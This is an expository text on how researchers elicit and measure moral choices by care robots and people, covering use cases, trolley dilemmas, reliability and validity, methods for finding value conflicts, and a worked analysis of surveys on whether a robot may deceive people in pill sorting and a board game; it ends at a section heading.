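# Eliciting Moral Choices from Robots and People: Use Cases, Study Protocols and Measurement

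## What a value-laden decision is and how one is elicited

Robots that work among people sometimes face moral choices. Researchers study these choices by describing or staging a situation and recording what a person, a robot or the robot's software chooses. In a common example, a care-home robot brings a resident his medicine and he refuses to take it. The robot can tell a nurse, which may spare him pain, or leave the choice to him, which respects his right to decide about his own body.

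Suppose the robot had every relevant fact: what the drug does, how much the man will probably suffer without it, that his mind is clear, and that the nurse will press him once she hears. Two nurses could accept all of this and still disagree about whether the robot should report the refusal, because one gives more weight to the pain and the other to his wishes. The facts determine how much is at stake on each side, which is why missing a vitamin pill differs from missing a heart drug, but they don't determine how to weigh one side against the other.

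In *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, Anderson and Anderson give each option in this example one score for preventing harm and one for respecting autonomy. Staying silent scores (−1, 1) and notifying an overseer scores (1, −1). Each pair adds up to zero, so the scores alone favour neither option. A separate judgment that preventing harm matters more in this case breaks the tie. Only after this judgment can Anderson and Anderson subtract the worse option's scores from the better option's, and their system stores the case as the result, (2, −2). If the judgment had favoured silence, the same facts would have produced (−2, 2). Their software, GenEth, generalises from such judgments, so the weights in its rules come from them. Working with an ethicist, Anderson and Anderson used GenEth to derive a rule for medication reminders. Under that rule, the robot notifies the overseer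 whenever doing so scores at least one degree higher than silence on preventing harm, however much lower it scores on autonomy.

A *value-laden decision* is a choice between options that serve different values, so facts alone do not settle it. In *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions*, Abbo, Belpaeme and Spitale (2025) describe the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's view that values are deeply held beliefs that move people towards goals such as independence or justice. They prefer the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's looser account, in which calling a thing good means saying that it has other properties that give people reasons to treat it in certain ways. Scanlon's account fits the medicine case well enough, because the man's refusal is a reason for the robot to keep quiet, his likely pain is a reason for it to speak, and it cannot act on both.

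This definition leaves open whether a right answer exists. Anderson and Anderson think that ethicists agree on the right action in many particular cases, and that robots should stay out of any domain where ethicists cannot agree. Millar (2016), in *An Ethics Evaluation Tool for Automating Ethical Decision-Making in Robots*, holds that some cases have no objective answer. One of his examples is C-bot, an imaginary home-care robot that looks after Mia, an alcoholic with a broken pelvis. The robot calculates that she has drunk more than its safety settings allow and refuses to bring her another drink. Nobody disputes how much she has drunk, but Mia thinks that what she drinks at home is her own business, while a manufacturer worried about liability would think the limit reasonable.

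However C-bot behaves, someone has made the choice for Mia in advance, and by default that person is an engineer. Many people object to this. Millar cites a poll by the Open Roboethics initiative about a self-driving car that must kill either its passenger or a child, in which 77% of participants said engineers did not have the moral authority to decide how the car should respond. This objection is a large part of the case for surveying people. Designers can learn from a survey whose expectations they are about to override, even though it cannot establish that the majority is right.

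People do not seem to rank values the same way in every case. In the interviews for *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings* (2025), all the groups agreed that a robot may urge a resident to attend therapy but that the resident's decision comes first. However, safety came first in one answer about a case where staff might be unable to find the resident afterwards. Small design details raise similar conflicts. *Designing Automation Boundaries for Trustworthy Smart Medication Support* (2026) compares home systems that require the user's confirmation, act automatically but allow an undo, or do everything automatically. It also lists ethical questions, including whether sharing a user's medication data requires consent.

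### From a use case to a study protocol

The refused medicine is a *use case*, meaning a concrete task, setting and set of people in which a robot would have to make a value-laden decision. It becomes a *scenario* once a researcher fixes the details and writes, films, simulates or stages it. For example, the resident is 81, the drug is for blood pressure, he has refused it twice, and the nurse is down the corridor. A researcher can create dozens of scenarios from one use case. A feature that the researcher varies on purpose, such as the seriousness of the illness, is a *factor*.

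The researcher also has to choose a response format. In a *forced choice*, the subject must pick one of the options and cannot answer "it depends". This makes answers easy to count, but it rules out asking the man why he is refusing, which is probably what a sensible carer would do first. The *study protocol* is the full plan for all these decisions, including participants, scenarios, order, instructions, measures and analysis.

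### Whose choice the study records

A study can ask people what they would do themselves. The participant imagines being the carer and says whether they would tell the nurse. The answer is a forecast of the participant's own conduct, and people may act differently when the consequences are real.

A study can instead ask participants to judge what a robot should do, or whether a robot that has already acted did the right thing. Researchers call the judgments of ordinary adults *folk morality*, to distinguish them from those of ethics experts. *Toward Ethical Robotic Behavior in Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (Chen, Surendran and colleagues, 2022) surveyed both groups about pill sorting with an older adult and game playing with a child.

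A study can also record what a robot, or the model that runs it, picks instead of asking people for their opinions. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) does this for large language models, the kind of software behind chatbots, acting as a social robot's decision-maker. Its nine base scenarios combine each of three trade-offs (many against few, young against old, higher against lower status) with each of three settings (care, education and public-facing services). In one, a care robot has time for a single therapy session and must choose between a group of three residents with dementia and one resident who needs a session alone. Whoever goes without will have a distressed night. Both sides of each scenario face comparable harms, so that a model's pick reflects how it trades off the values rather than a difference in the stakes.

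These are different measurements, and a result from one does not carry over to another. A woman who would report her own father's refusal may not want a machine to report it. A language model's choice is evidence about that model, not about whether anyone would approve. Which question is asked matters even when all the respondents are people. *Being blind (or not) to scenarios used in sacrificial dilemmas* (2024) describes experiments in which some participants said whether they would kill and others said whether killing would be acceptable. Those who said what they would do leaned more towards doing nothing and were less sensitive to moral norms than those who judged acceptability.

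### The trolley problem and its labels

Much of the method and most of the vocabulary come from a family of thought experiments started by the philosopher Philippa Foot. *The Trolley Problem* (Thomson, 1985) gives the two best-known versions. In the *switch* version, a runaway trolley is heading for five workmen, and a bystander can throw a switch that sends it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In the *footbridge* version, the only way to stop the trolley is to shove a very heavy man off a bridge into its path. Both are *sacrificial dilemmas*, scenarios in which harming one person would prevent greater harm to others.

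In both cases one person dies instead of five, yet Thomson thought that the bystander may throw the switch but may not shove the man. She argued that throwing the switch makes an existing threat fall on fewer people, by a means that does not itself infringe anyone's rights. Shoving a man off a bridge infringes his rights even if he survives.

Thomson reports that everybody she had asked about the footbridge case said that shoving the victim was impermissible. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) reports responses from 70,000 visitors to a website. Averaged over the countries, 81% chose the sacrifice in the switch version and 51% in the footbridge version. Thomson would have predicted the higher figure for the switch version, but not that half would accept the sacrifice in the footbridge version. The difference in wording explains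 little of this gap, because Awad and colleagues asked what the man on the bridge *should* do, and anyone who says that he should push presumably also thinks that he may. The difference in who was asked probably explains more. Thomson was reporting informal conversations, while the website drew a young crowd, and Awad and colleagues cite other research in which about 45 to 60% of people born after 1990 accepted footbridge-type sacrifices.

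Researchers call the decision to sacrifice the one a *utilitarian choice*, after the theory that the act with the best overall outcome is right. They call the refusal a *deontological choice*, after theories based on duties and rules such as "do not kill". *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms* (2023) uses the more careful phrase "characteristically utilitarian". The caution is necessary because the labels describe responses, and a response does not show that the person holds the matching theory or that the theory is correct.

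Kahane (2015), in *Sidetracked by trolleys*, explains why the inference fails. The core of utilitarianism is impartial concern for everyone's good, which only sometimes requires breaking a moral rule. An egoist breaks moral rules too. Kahane also points to experiments in which the rate of "utilitarian" answers depended strongly on whether the people to be sacrificed or saved were compatriots or foreigners, which should not matter to a utilitarian. Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2015), in *'Utilitarian' judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern*, object to the terminology for the same reason.

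The deontological label has a similar weakness. In the standard dilemmas, refusing to sacrifice the one always means doing nothing. *To kill or not to kill* (2023), a review of the available measures, notes that a person may refuse simply from reluctance to interfere in events. The CNI model separates these influences by varying whether the benefits of acting outweigh the costs and whether a moral norm forbids or demands the action. As *Beyond Trolleyology* (2024) explains, the pattern of answers across the four resulting versions gives separate estimates of sensitivity to consequences (C), sensitivity to norms (N) and a general preference for inaction (I).

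The labels often fit everyday robot decisions poorly. "Keep patients from harm" and "respect a patient's refusal" are both rules, so a person who wants the robot to call the nurse and a person who wants it to stay silent could both claim to be following a rule.

### Reliability, validity and comparison

*Reliability* is the degree to which a measurement gives the same result when nothing relevant has changed. A participant's answer is unreliable if they read a scenario on Monday and say the nurse should be told of the refusal, then read it again on Thursday and say the refusal should be kept private. *Response stability* measures reliability as how often a subject gives the same answer when asked the same question again. One source of unreliability is the *position effect*, a change in the answer caused only by the position or order of the options, as when a language model picks option A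 whichever action is listed there.

*Validity* is the degree to which a study measures what the researcher says it measures. Footbridge answers have doubtful validity as a measure of concern for the greater good, for the reasons Kahane gives, even if they are highly reliable. Someone who does not much mind harming strangers could choose to push the man every time, and the stable score would reflect that indifference rather than concern for the greater good.

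*External validity* is narrower and means the degree to which a result holds outside the study. About 20,000 of the website's visitors filled in a questionnaire about themselves. Of these, 75% were men, 75% were under 32 and 73% had been to college. This sample is a poor basis for estimating what care home residents would say, and adding more visitors of the same kind would not improve it.

Most studies compare answers across versions of a scenario. In a *between-subjects* comparison, different people see different versions. For example, half the participants might read about a robot nurse and the other half about a human one. In a *within-subjects* comparison, the same people see every version. Awad and colleagues, for example, gave each visitor the switch, the footbridge and a third trolley case in random order. The within-subjects design needs fewer people because each participant is their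 own baseline, but an early answer can influence a later one. A participant who has just chosen to throw the switch may feel bound to be consistent on the footbridge. Random order spreads that influence evenly over the cases but does not remove it.

### The steps of a protocol

A researcher planning a study has to make the following decisions, roughly in this order. Data analysis comes late in the list, but a careful researcher writes the analysis plan before the first participant arrives.

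1. Choose a use case in which values really do conflict and neither option is plainly better.
2. Write the set of scenarios, and decide which factors to vary and which details to hold constant.
3. Decide who makes the choice, whom the participants judge, and exactly what question they answer.
4. Decide whether the choice stays hypothetical or has real consequences for someone.
5. Stage the scenario if a text or a film will not do. This may take a *confederate*, a person who works for the experimenter and plays a part, such as the reluctant patient. In a *Wizard of Oz study*, a hidden person controls a robot that seems to act by itself.
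6. If the subject is a robot or a model, fix the software version, the instructions it receives and the order of the options.
7. Settle how often to repeat each question, how many participants and scenarios the comparison needs, and how to analyse the answers.
8. Work out which conclusions the design can support, and for which people, robots and situations.

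## Choosing a situation in which values conflict

A researcher looking for a use case starts by writing down what the robot does or will do, for whom, in which rooms, and what it can sense, say and move. Then they look for moments in the robot's work when one person could reasonably want it to do one thing and someone else could want the opposite. Published work already describes some of these moments. To find others, the researcher has to ask the people who live or work with robots.

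### Published accounts

*Improving Public Engagement with Ethical Complexities of Assistive Robots*, by Menon, Carta and colleagues, takes three examples from earlier research on home robots. In the first, a user asks for an alcoholic drink, as Mia does in Millar's example. In the second, a user wants privacy in a slippery bathroom, where she may also need physical help. In the third, a user has the robot do all the lifting and fetching, and slowly loses the strength to do it himself. All three could happen in an ordinary home, but the third is the hardest to turn into a study because the harm builds up over months and no single choice causes it.

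Abbo and colleagues built a checklist, the HRI (human-robot interaction) Value Compass, to make this kind of search more systematic. They narrowed 734 records down to 43 papers on social robots in care, education and the home, extracted 235 passages about values, and sorted these into 24 topics under nine values. Six experts in the ethics and philosophy of technology then criticised the list in two focus groups. On their advice, Abbo and colleagues replaced honour with dignity and equality with equity. The final list has 26 topics under eight values: agency, connectedness, privacy, autonomy, equity, dignity, virtue and welfare. In an online tool, the researcher first describes who the users are, what they want, and where and when the robot works, then works through questions about each topic in turn.

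Anderson and Anderson's scores for the medicine case put everything on the man's side under autonomy, but the Compass makes finer distinctions. Agency covers physical freedom, including freedom from force. Autonomy covers freedom from outside influence on a person's thinking, and privacy covers who sees what the robot records. A robot that tells the nurse about the refusal passes on something the man may have wanted to keep quiet and exposes him to her persuasion, but it does not force him to swallow anything. A researcher who notices this will probably specify in the scenario whether the man asked the robot not to tell anyone about the refusal.

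Twenty HRI researchers tried the Compass on two scenarios each, which took them 70 minutes on average. They rated their agreement with statements about the tool on a five-point scale. The mean was 4.05 for whether it had helped them find values they would otherwise have missed, but only 2.90 for whether they would use it in future studies. Nobody did the task without the tool, so these ratings are opinions and don't measure how much it helped. The Compass produces only a list of values, and the researcher has to find two that conflict. Some scenario sets for language models come directly from reviews of social robotics.

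### Interviews

Interviews can reveal conflicts that nobody has published. In *From Moral Will to Moral Skill*, a Delft thesis, Landuyt (2026) studied how a care robot should move through corridors. The interview script for healthcare workers includes questions about how they set priorities when one patient is crying and another has a critical alarm, whether a visitor's needs have ever conflicted with a patient's medical needs, and who is responsible if a patient refuses medicine that a robot delivers.

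In probably the most useful part of the script for finding use cases, the interviewer hands over a list of proposed rules for the robot. One rule requires the robot to always give way to people. The interviewer asks whether the robot should sometimes have priority, for instance when it is carrying urgent blood samples, and whether strictly obeying the rules could ever endanger a patient. Each exception a nurse can describe is a candidate use case, because the rule protects one value and the exception protects another.

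Asking people about incidents is safer than asking for their opinions about values, because people use the same word for different things. One engineer told Landuyt that attentiveness was a trigger, meaning that a sensor detects a patient leaving the bed and sends an alarm. A care worker described a robot that moves along with a person and invites them to join in. If a researcher asked both whether attentiveness conflicts with privacy, they would be answering different questions.

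In a later round, stakeholders watched videos of the same robot moving in two styles. The scenes were a busy hallway, a narrow pass and a nurse rushing to an emergency. With standard navigation software, the robot held a straight line and reacted late. With the other software, it curved away from people early and yielded. Based on interviews with 20 stakeholders, Landuyt concludes that people judged the same behaviour differently in different care settings. According to Landuyt, hospital respondents valued the predictable style, while care-home respondents preferred the yielding style and saw the predictable robot's habit of stopping and waiting as a lack of reciprocity.

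The individual choices, which Landuyt lists for 16 of the 20, support a weaker claim.

| Scene | Care-home respondents choosing the yielding robot | Hospital respondents choosing the yielding robot |
|---|---|---|
| Busy hallway | 3 of 7 | 1 of 6 |
| Narrow pass | 1 of 7 | 1 of 6 |
| Emergency | 6 of 7 | 5 of 6 |

Most care-home respondents chose the standard robot in both ordinary corridor scenes. Responses differed visibly between the settings only in the busy hallway, and with groups this small the difference could easily be chance. The reasons people gave are more useful than the counts. One roboticist, for example, said that noise often does not matter in care homes because many residents hear poorly, although quiet is a standard requirement for hospital robots. Choosing between a quiet robot and an audible one might therefore involve a real conflict in a hospital but hardly any in a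 care home, so the use case has to specify the setting.

Researchers can also look for value conflicts in the robot's software. For the yielding style, Landuyt found a hard-coded weight of 11 on keeping to one side when passing a person and a hard-coded weight of 2 on progress towards the goal. Landuyt reads this as valuing politeness 5.5 times as highly as efficiency, which is only right if the two terms have comparable scales. Even so, whoever set the weights made a value-laden decision, and a researcher could turn it into a question for nurses and residents.

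### Expert panels

A panel can compare several options and argue about them. Verdiesen and Dignum (2023), in *Value elicitation on a scenario of autonomous weapon system deployment*, ran two online panels with experts from the military, government, industry, research and a non-governmental organisation. They invited 33 people, of whom 14 took part and 12 gave usable answers. In their scenario, an armed autonomous aircraft protects soldiers who are clearing a road of bombs, and it detects movement behind a rock 300 metres from them. The experts ranked six options:

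- A: the system recognises weapons aimed at the soldiers, warns them and does nothing more.
- B: it recognises the weapons and asks permission to attack.
- C: it recognises the weapons and attacks without asking.
- D: it identifies three armed people as members of an opposing group by facial recognition, with 99% confidence, and attacks without asking.
- E: it makes the same identification, shares it with the commander and asks permission to attack.
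- F: none of these is acceptable.

Before the session, each expert wrote down one advantage and one disadvantage of every option and ranked them all. During the session, they ticked the values relevant to each option, noted whether the option promoted or threatened each value, discussed the values as a group and ranked the options again. The first combined ranking was A, B, E, C, D, F and the second was A, B, E, D, C, F. Verdiesen and Dignum conclude that discussing values changes how acceptable people find the options. The evidence for this is thin, because only C and D swapped places and most participants said that they had not changed their order or had not meant to. No comparison group ranked the options twice without a discussion, and people may well swap two closely ranked options when they repeat a ranking.

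Researchers can learn more about where values conflict from the participants' discussion. An expert in computer vision thought 99% confidence was too uncertain, while military participants without that expertise took the figure as a sign of reliability. Another participant objected to the image recognition on privacy grounds. Participants also named values missing from the prepared list of 16, including precaution and the mental health of the troops. But they could not add options, because Verdiesen and Dignum had fixed these in advance. For example, an expert who wanted the aircraft to fly round the rock for a better look could not include that in the ranking. Verdiesen and Dignum acknowledge this as a limitation, since participants help to formulate the options in the original method.

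### Workshops

Participants in the EETAS (Ethical Trade-offs in Autonomous Systems) workshops write the conflicts themselves. The developers first describe the robot in plain language and work with a facilitator to list principles that should govern it, such as physical safety, obedience, privacy and fairness. Teams of four to ten people then invent scenarios in which at least two principles conflict. They can start by asking who might use a function, who might suffer from it, and when the user might prefer to do without it.

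Alternatively, they can use a method borrowed from industrial hazard analysis and combine each principle with the guidewords "too much", "not enough", "uniformly", "inconsistently" and "unequally". In the medicine case, "obeys commands, too much" suggests a robot that hides a dangerous refusal because the man told it to. "Promotes long-term health, too much" suggests one that reports a missed vitamin pill. The facilitator checks that each scenario is a conflict of principles and not just bad behaviour, such as a faulty robot dropping the pills on the floor.

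Teams then swap scenarios. Each team decides whether the robot could really face the other team's scenario, which behaviour it prefers, and what change in the design or setting would lead the team to accept a different behaviour. Teams can score points for each answer, with the most points for the last. Researchers can also use the last answer, because anything that would change people's minds is a natural factor to vary.

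Menon and colleagues tried the workshop with fewer than 20 people, who used the three questions rather than the guidewords. They later filmed five scenarios taken from the workshop or inspired by it. In one, the robot tells a user, in front of others, that a medicine is making her health problem worse, and proposes stopping it. She refuses and tells the robot to go on managing her health so she does not have to. In another, the robot persuades someone to have a medical examination by falsely claiming that the others present have had one. In a third, the robot gives two people drinks of different sizes and explains aloud that their bodies need different amounts of energy.

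Participants without a robotics background rated their understanding of such trade-offs at 2.6 out of 5 before the workshop and 3.8 after it. They felt better informed, but the ratings give little evidence of how good the scenarios were, because Menon and colleagues did not compare them with scenarios that researchers had written alone.

### Tests for a usable situation

Many of the situations this search produces will not work in a study. A researcher can use five tests to rule them out.

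**At least two values favour different actions.** A situation can involve many values without any conflict. When a resident collapses, concern for his health, his dignity and his family's wishes will normally all favour calling for help. There is also no real conflict if one value always takes priority, however slightly it is affected. Anderson and Anderson's rule, which puts preventing harm first, comes close to this. A robot following it has nothing to weigh in the medicine case, although people might still disagree about what it should do.

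**No option is best on every value.** One option *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every value and better on at least one. If one option dominates all the others, nearly everyone will choose it, and their answers will not show how they weigh the values. The emergency scene in Landuyt's study may come close to having a dominant option, since 14 of the 16 listed respondents chose the yielding robot. Moving aside helps the nurse and her patient, and delays the robot by a few seconds. The researcher should also consider options that the scenario leaves out, because participants will think of them.

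**The robot could face the situation and carry out each option.** Landuyt's robot avoided collisions using a laser scanner about 20 centimetres above the floor, and its collision-avoidance system did not use the camera in its head. A scenario in which this robot slows down because a patient looks frightened would therefore need an ability its navigation lacked. If the robot does not exist yet, the researcher can list the abilities the scenario assumes and ask an engineer whether they are realistic.

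**The stakes are believable.** One group of scenarios in *Human-in-the-Loop Ethical AI for Social Robots*, an online survey from California State University, Fullerton, asks whether a robot may bend the law to assist a suicide. People can have sincere views on that, but few will ever see a robot in such a position. In *Users’ Perspectives on Value Awareness in Social Robots*, Abbo and Belpaeme warn that research on home robots should not get stuck on spectacular dilemmas, as they think the debate about self-driving cars did. Stakes can also be too low, since people won't struggle with a choice about a vitamin pill. Someone who does the job described in the scenario can say what would probably happen under each option.

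**An observer can see which option the robot or person chose.** "Close the door before helping him undress" is an observable option, unlike "respect his dignity". A choice to stay silent is harder to observe because it looks the same as a slow reply or a broken connection. Researchers can address this by setting a deadline and having the robot log its decision.

### Repairing the medicine case

Suppose a researcher writes the following first draft. An 81-year-old man with a clear mind refuses his blood-pressure tablet at noon. He tells the robot that the tablet makes him feel sick on an empty stomach and that he will take it after lunch. His care plan lets him take it at any time before the evening. The researcher wants to know whether people think the robot should tell the nurse or keep quiet, and draws a table of options against values.

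| Option | Protecting his health | Respecting his decision | Keeping his confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the nurse now | Good: he will probably take it | Poor: she will press him | Poor |
| Say nothing and do not offer it again | Poor: he may miss the dose | Good | Good |
| Bring it back after lunch | Good: he has agreed to take it then | Good | Good |

The third option dominates the other two. It is as good as telling the nurse for the man's health and better for the other two values, and it is better than silence for his health and as good for the other two. A participant who chooses it may care mainly about the man's health or mainly about his independence, and researchers cannot tell which from the answer.

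The scenario itself has to rule out the third option, because leaving it off the answer sheet is not enough. Some participants would choose silence because they assumed that the robot would try again after lunch, and the researcher would wrongly count them as putting the man's decision before his health.

In the repaired version, the man takes a drug that prevents blood clots, and according to his care plan, missing a dose raises his risk of a stroke. He has eaten. When the robot asked why he was refusing, he said he was tired of taking pills and did not want the nurse to know. The robot came back once, and he refused again. If he does not take the dose within the next half hour, it counts as missed.

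| Option | Protecting his health | Respecting his decision | Keeping his confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the nurse now | Good: she may persuade him in time | Poor: she will press him | Poor |
| Say nothing | Poor: he misses the dose | Good | Good |
| Bring it back in an hour | Poor: he misses the dose | Fair: the robot is nagging him | Good |

Staying silent now dominates coming back in an hour, so the researcher can drop that option. Neither of the two remaining options dominates the other. Staying silent is better in two columns and telling the nurse is better in one, but this count doesn't show that staying silent is the better choice. The entries are rough ranks that can't be added up, and the number of columns depends on how finely the researcher has divided the values. Someone can read the table correctly and still think that a stroke matters more than the other two columns together.

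A nurse should read the draft before any participant does. She might point out that staff in her home must record every refusal, so a robot there could not simply say nothing. The researcher could then replace silence with "record the refusal on the chart, which the nurse will read at six o'clock". This option still leaves the man alone for the afternoon at some risk to his health, and the home might actually program it. It also solves the problem of observing silence, because each option now produces either a message to the nurse or an entry on the chart.

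### Whose conflicts get studied

Researchers' own values affect a study before anyone answers a question, because the researchers decide which conflicts to include. In the California State University, Fullerton survey, the researchers wrote the dilemmas, and the public chooses among answers that may later help to train robots. A respondent might think the real problem with care robots is that they let managers watch the staff. But the questions cover only assisted suicide, honesty, rescue and disaster response, and recruiting more respondents would not change that.

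Participants can suggest conflicts that a researcher would miss. Abbo and Belpaeme ran four focus groups in which 17 Italians aged 15 to 29 designed robots for the home. One participant imagined a small, believable conflict about whose wishes count, in which one person tells the robot to clean the table and another tells it not to. The robot asks why and learns that the second person wants another glass of water.

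Abbo and Belpaeme found that participants were largely unconcerned about a mismatch between a robot's behaviour and their own values, and concluded that researchers have to identify the moral problems. That conclusion is too strong for a study of 17 young people, none of whom was old enough to be a typical user of a care robot. The participants also had plenty to say once the facilitator asked about conflicting orders, and nine of the 12 design groups wanted an owner or administrator in charge of the robot. People may be good at judging conflicts even if they are bad at spotting them unprompted. If so, a researcher could show participants one worked example and then ask them to describe something similar that has happened to them.

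Participatory methods also depend on who takes part. In the EETAS pilot, 93% of participants had a background in design and 43% in robotics. Menon and colleagues note that people who like new technology are more likely to volunteer for such studies, while the future users of assistive robots are often old or frail. They therefore made a digital version that people can use alone, without attending a workshop. This makes it easier to take part, but participants lose much of the influence they had in the workshop. Instead of writing scenarios or choosing principles, they move sliders to show their priorities in scenes selected by the developers and the facilitator. The Compass's sources are similarly biased. Its 43 papers came from researchers in North America and Western Europe, and its focus groups consisted of ethics experts rather than residents or nurses.

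Even with a well-chosen group of residents and staff, the researcher would make the final selection, and the five tests favour conflicts that lead to one visible choice. A situation in which a resident slowly loses her strength because the robot does everything for her would probably fail the last test, and so would one in which her family visits less because the robot keeps her company. Both may matter more to her than a single missed pill. A researcher can reduce this bias by involving residents and staff while the options are still open. The researcher can also publish the full list of proposed situations, with who proposed each one and why any were dropped, so that readers can see which conflicts the study left out.

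## A worked use case: robot deception in pill sorting and a board game

In 2019 the roboticist Ronald Arkin and Jason Borenstein, both of Georgia Tech, and Alan Wagner of Penn State began a project on whether a robot may deceive people for their own good. They picked two use cases, asked lay people and philosophers about them, and used the answers to control a small humanoid robot. They published enough numbers for a reader to check how well each step supports the next.

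### The idea and the two tasks

The project grew out of the conflict between moral theories. A utilitarian may accept a lie that leaves everyone better off, while a follower of Immanuel Kant treats the duty not to lie as absolute. *Competing Ethical Frameworks Mediated by Moral Emotions in HRI* (Arkin, Borenstein and Wagner, 2019) proposed a robot that stores the recommendations of several theories and picks between them using simulated *moral emotions*, such as guilt and empathy. In the paper's sketch, the robot's empathy equals *a*(β − θ), where β is how strongly the situation calls for empathy, θ is a threshold set for the robot, and *a* is a weight between 0 and 1 for how much an empathic response is needed. A person close to tears would raise β, and the higher empathy score would push the robot towards one theory's recommendation.

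They wanted tasks in which the theories were likely to conflict. In one, an older adult is learning to sort pills into an organiser. People with memory problems can find this frustrating, and some give up out of embarrassment. A helper who praises bad work may keep the person practising, and learning to sort their own pills would make them more independent. But someone who believes a wrongly filled organiser is correct could take a fatal dose. Shim and Arkin (2016) had already run a study in which a robot gave older people deceptive feedback meant to help them.

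The other task is a game of Connect Four with a child. The adult can lose on purpose to keep the child happy, and the worst possible outcome is frustration. The researchers therefore treated pill sorting as the high-risk task and the game as the low-risk one.

Within each task they varied how well the person was doing and whether the person was calm or frustrated. In the game, but not in pill sorting, they also varied the kind of deception. The adult could play badly on purpose or let the child break the rules and say nothing. *From HHI to HRI* (Borenstein, Cruz and colleagues, 2023) suggests that playing badly is the lesser wrong, because a child who gets away with cheating has done something wrong too.

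The pill task has a weakness that the repaired medicine case was designed to avoid. The helper can give only false encouragement or an accurate assessment, but most people would think of something in between, such as "Monday to Thursday are right, so let's do Friday again together". Such honest encouragement protects the person's health and probably much of their motivation. Because it may be better than both available options, a vote against false praise is hard to interpret.

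### The surveys of 2020

Chen and colleagues collected 100 valid responses from lay people in January 2020 through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. In February they invited 30 ethics experts, defined as philosophy professors who teach ethics, and 22 answered.

The two groups did different jobs. Lay people said what they themselves thought was acceptable. According to *Informing a Robot Ethics Architecture through Folk and Expert Morality* (2022), the experts judged what a person would decide if that person were using a given theory. The original plan had three theories: utilitarianism, Kant's ethics and W. D. Ross's view that people have several duties, any of which can give way to a more important one. In the survey itself, Ross had gone and there were five:

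- utilitarianism
- Kantian ethics
- social justice theory, based on the work of John Rawls
- the ethics of care, which stresses relationships and the needs of people who depend on others
- virtue ethics, which looks to what a person of good character would do.

A professor who thinks Kant was wrong about lying still had to give a Kantian answer, so the survey does not record the experts' own views.

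Chen and colleagues then compared the two tasks in two situations. In the first, the older adult had made one mistake in sorting and the child one mistake in the game. In the second, the adult had sorted half the pills incorrectly and the child had lost five games in a row. All four people were frustrated, so neither comparison can show whether mood matters.

### McNemar's test

Each respondent gave a pair of answers, one on deceiving the adult and one on deceiving the child. Someone who answered yes to both or no to both treated the tasks alike, so only the *discordant* pairs, in which the answers differ, can show that people are stricter about one task than the other. McNemar's test checks whether the discordant pairs lean in one direction more than chance would explain.

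If the task made no difference, a discordant respondent would be as likely to accept deception only in the game as only in pill sorting, just as a fair coin is as likely to land heads as tails. The *p*-value is the probability, under that assumption, of a split at least as lopsided as the observed one. Suppose there are six discordant respondents and all of them accept deception only in the game. The probability of this is (1/2)⁶, or 1/64. All six accepting it only in pill sorting would be just as lopsided, so *p* is 2/64, or 0.03125. By convention, researchers call a result *significant* if *p* is below 0.05.

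Chen and colleagues report 0.03125 for the ethics of care after one mistake. Among 22 or fewer people, only a split of six people gives that value, so the result is based on six experts. The same arithmetic works for the other theories, and the table below shows the smallest split that gives each reported value.

| Source of the answers | *p* after one mistake | Smallest split | *p* after poor performance | Smallest split |
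|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lay people | 0.0553 | | 0.0000 | |
| Utilitarianism | 0.2188 | 5 to 1 | 0.002 | 10 to 0 |
| Kantian ethics | 0.0625 | 5 to 0 | 0.0323 | probably 6 to 0 |
| Social justice theory | 0.25 | 3 to 0 | 0.125 | 4 to 0 |
| Ethics of care | 0.03125 | 6 to 0 | 0.001 | 11 to 0 |
| Virtue ethics | 0.125 | 4 to 0 | 0.0078 | 8 to 0 |

The value of 0.0323 for Kantian ethics is probably a misprint for 0.0313, since no split of 22 or fewer people gives it.

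Chen and colleagues correctly conclude that, after one mistake, only the ethics of care showed a significant difference between the tasks, but the Kantian answers missed the threshold by a single expert. Five discordant pairs can never be significant in this test, because even a 5 to 0 split gives p = 0.0625. The results for Kantian ethics and social justice theory after one mistake are therefore very weak evidence about whether the answers under those theories differ between the tasks. Running six tests for each situation also raises the chance that at least one comes out significant by luck. A common correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of 0.0083. With that correction, the difference for the ethics of care after one mistake would no longer be significant. After poor performance, the differences for the lay answers and three theories would still be significant,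 but the difference for Kantian ethics would not.

The results for poor performance are thus fairly solid evidence that these respondents were stricter about the pills. Chen and colleagues also suggest that performance is an important factor in whether to deceive, because more theories reached significance after poor performance than after one mistake. This does not follow, since a result can be significant in one situation and not in another even when the two hardly differ. They needed to compare each person's answers about the same task at the two levels of performance, which McNemar's test could also do.

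The Kantian row is also odd because at least five experts gave different Kantian answers for the pills and the game after a single mistake. If lying is always wrong, both answers should be no. The experts may have thought that losing on purpose isn't a lie, because everyone knows that players sometimes hide what they are doing. If so, the tasks differ in what counts as deception as well as in how dangerous it is.

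### Missing answers and tangled factors

Unlike the lay people, the experts could answer "uncertain." Chen and colleagues dropped these answers, which made up 22% of the expert answers on pill sorting and 38% on the game. McNemar's test compares paired answers, so it excludes any expert who was uncertain about either task. If every expert who was uncertain about pill sorting was also uncertain about the game, about 14 of the 22 experts would remain on average. If no expert was uncertain about both, about nine would remain.

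An expert could choose "uncertain" because they did not know a theory well, in which case dropping the answer makes sense. But they could also choose it because they knew the theory well and thought it did not clearly settle the case. This second kind of answer is a finding about the theory, and may be the most important one for a robot because it identifies situations in which the robot has no guidance. A separate option for each reason would have distinguished them. Among the lay people, a yes counts the same whether the person was torn or sure.

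A larger problem with comparing the tasks is that they differ in more than risk. The game is less risky than the pill sorting, but it also involves a child instead of an older adult, play instead of health care, and a robot that deliberately plays badly or ignores cheating instead of giving false praise. The levels of performance do not match either, since a half-wrong pillbox is dangerous and five lost games are not. Chen and colleagues suggest that people were stricter about the pills because mistakes there can have serious consequences. This is plausible, but the result would have been the same if respondents thought that a robot should tell adults the truth but may deceive children to let them have fun.

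### The survey of 2023

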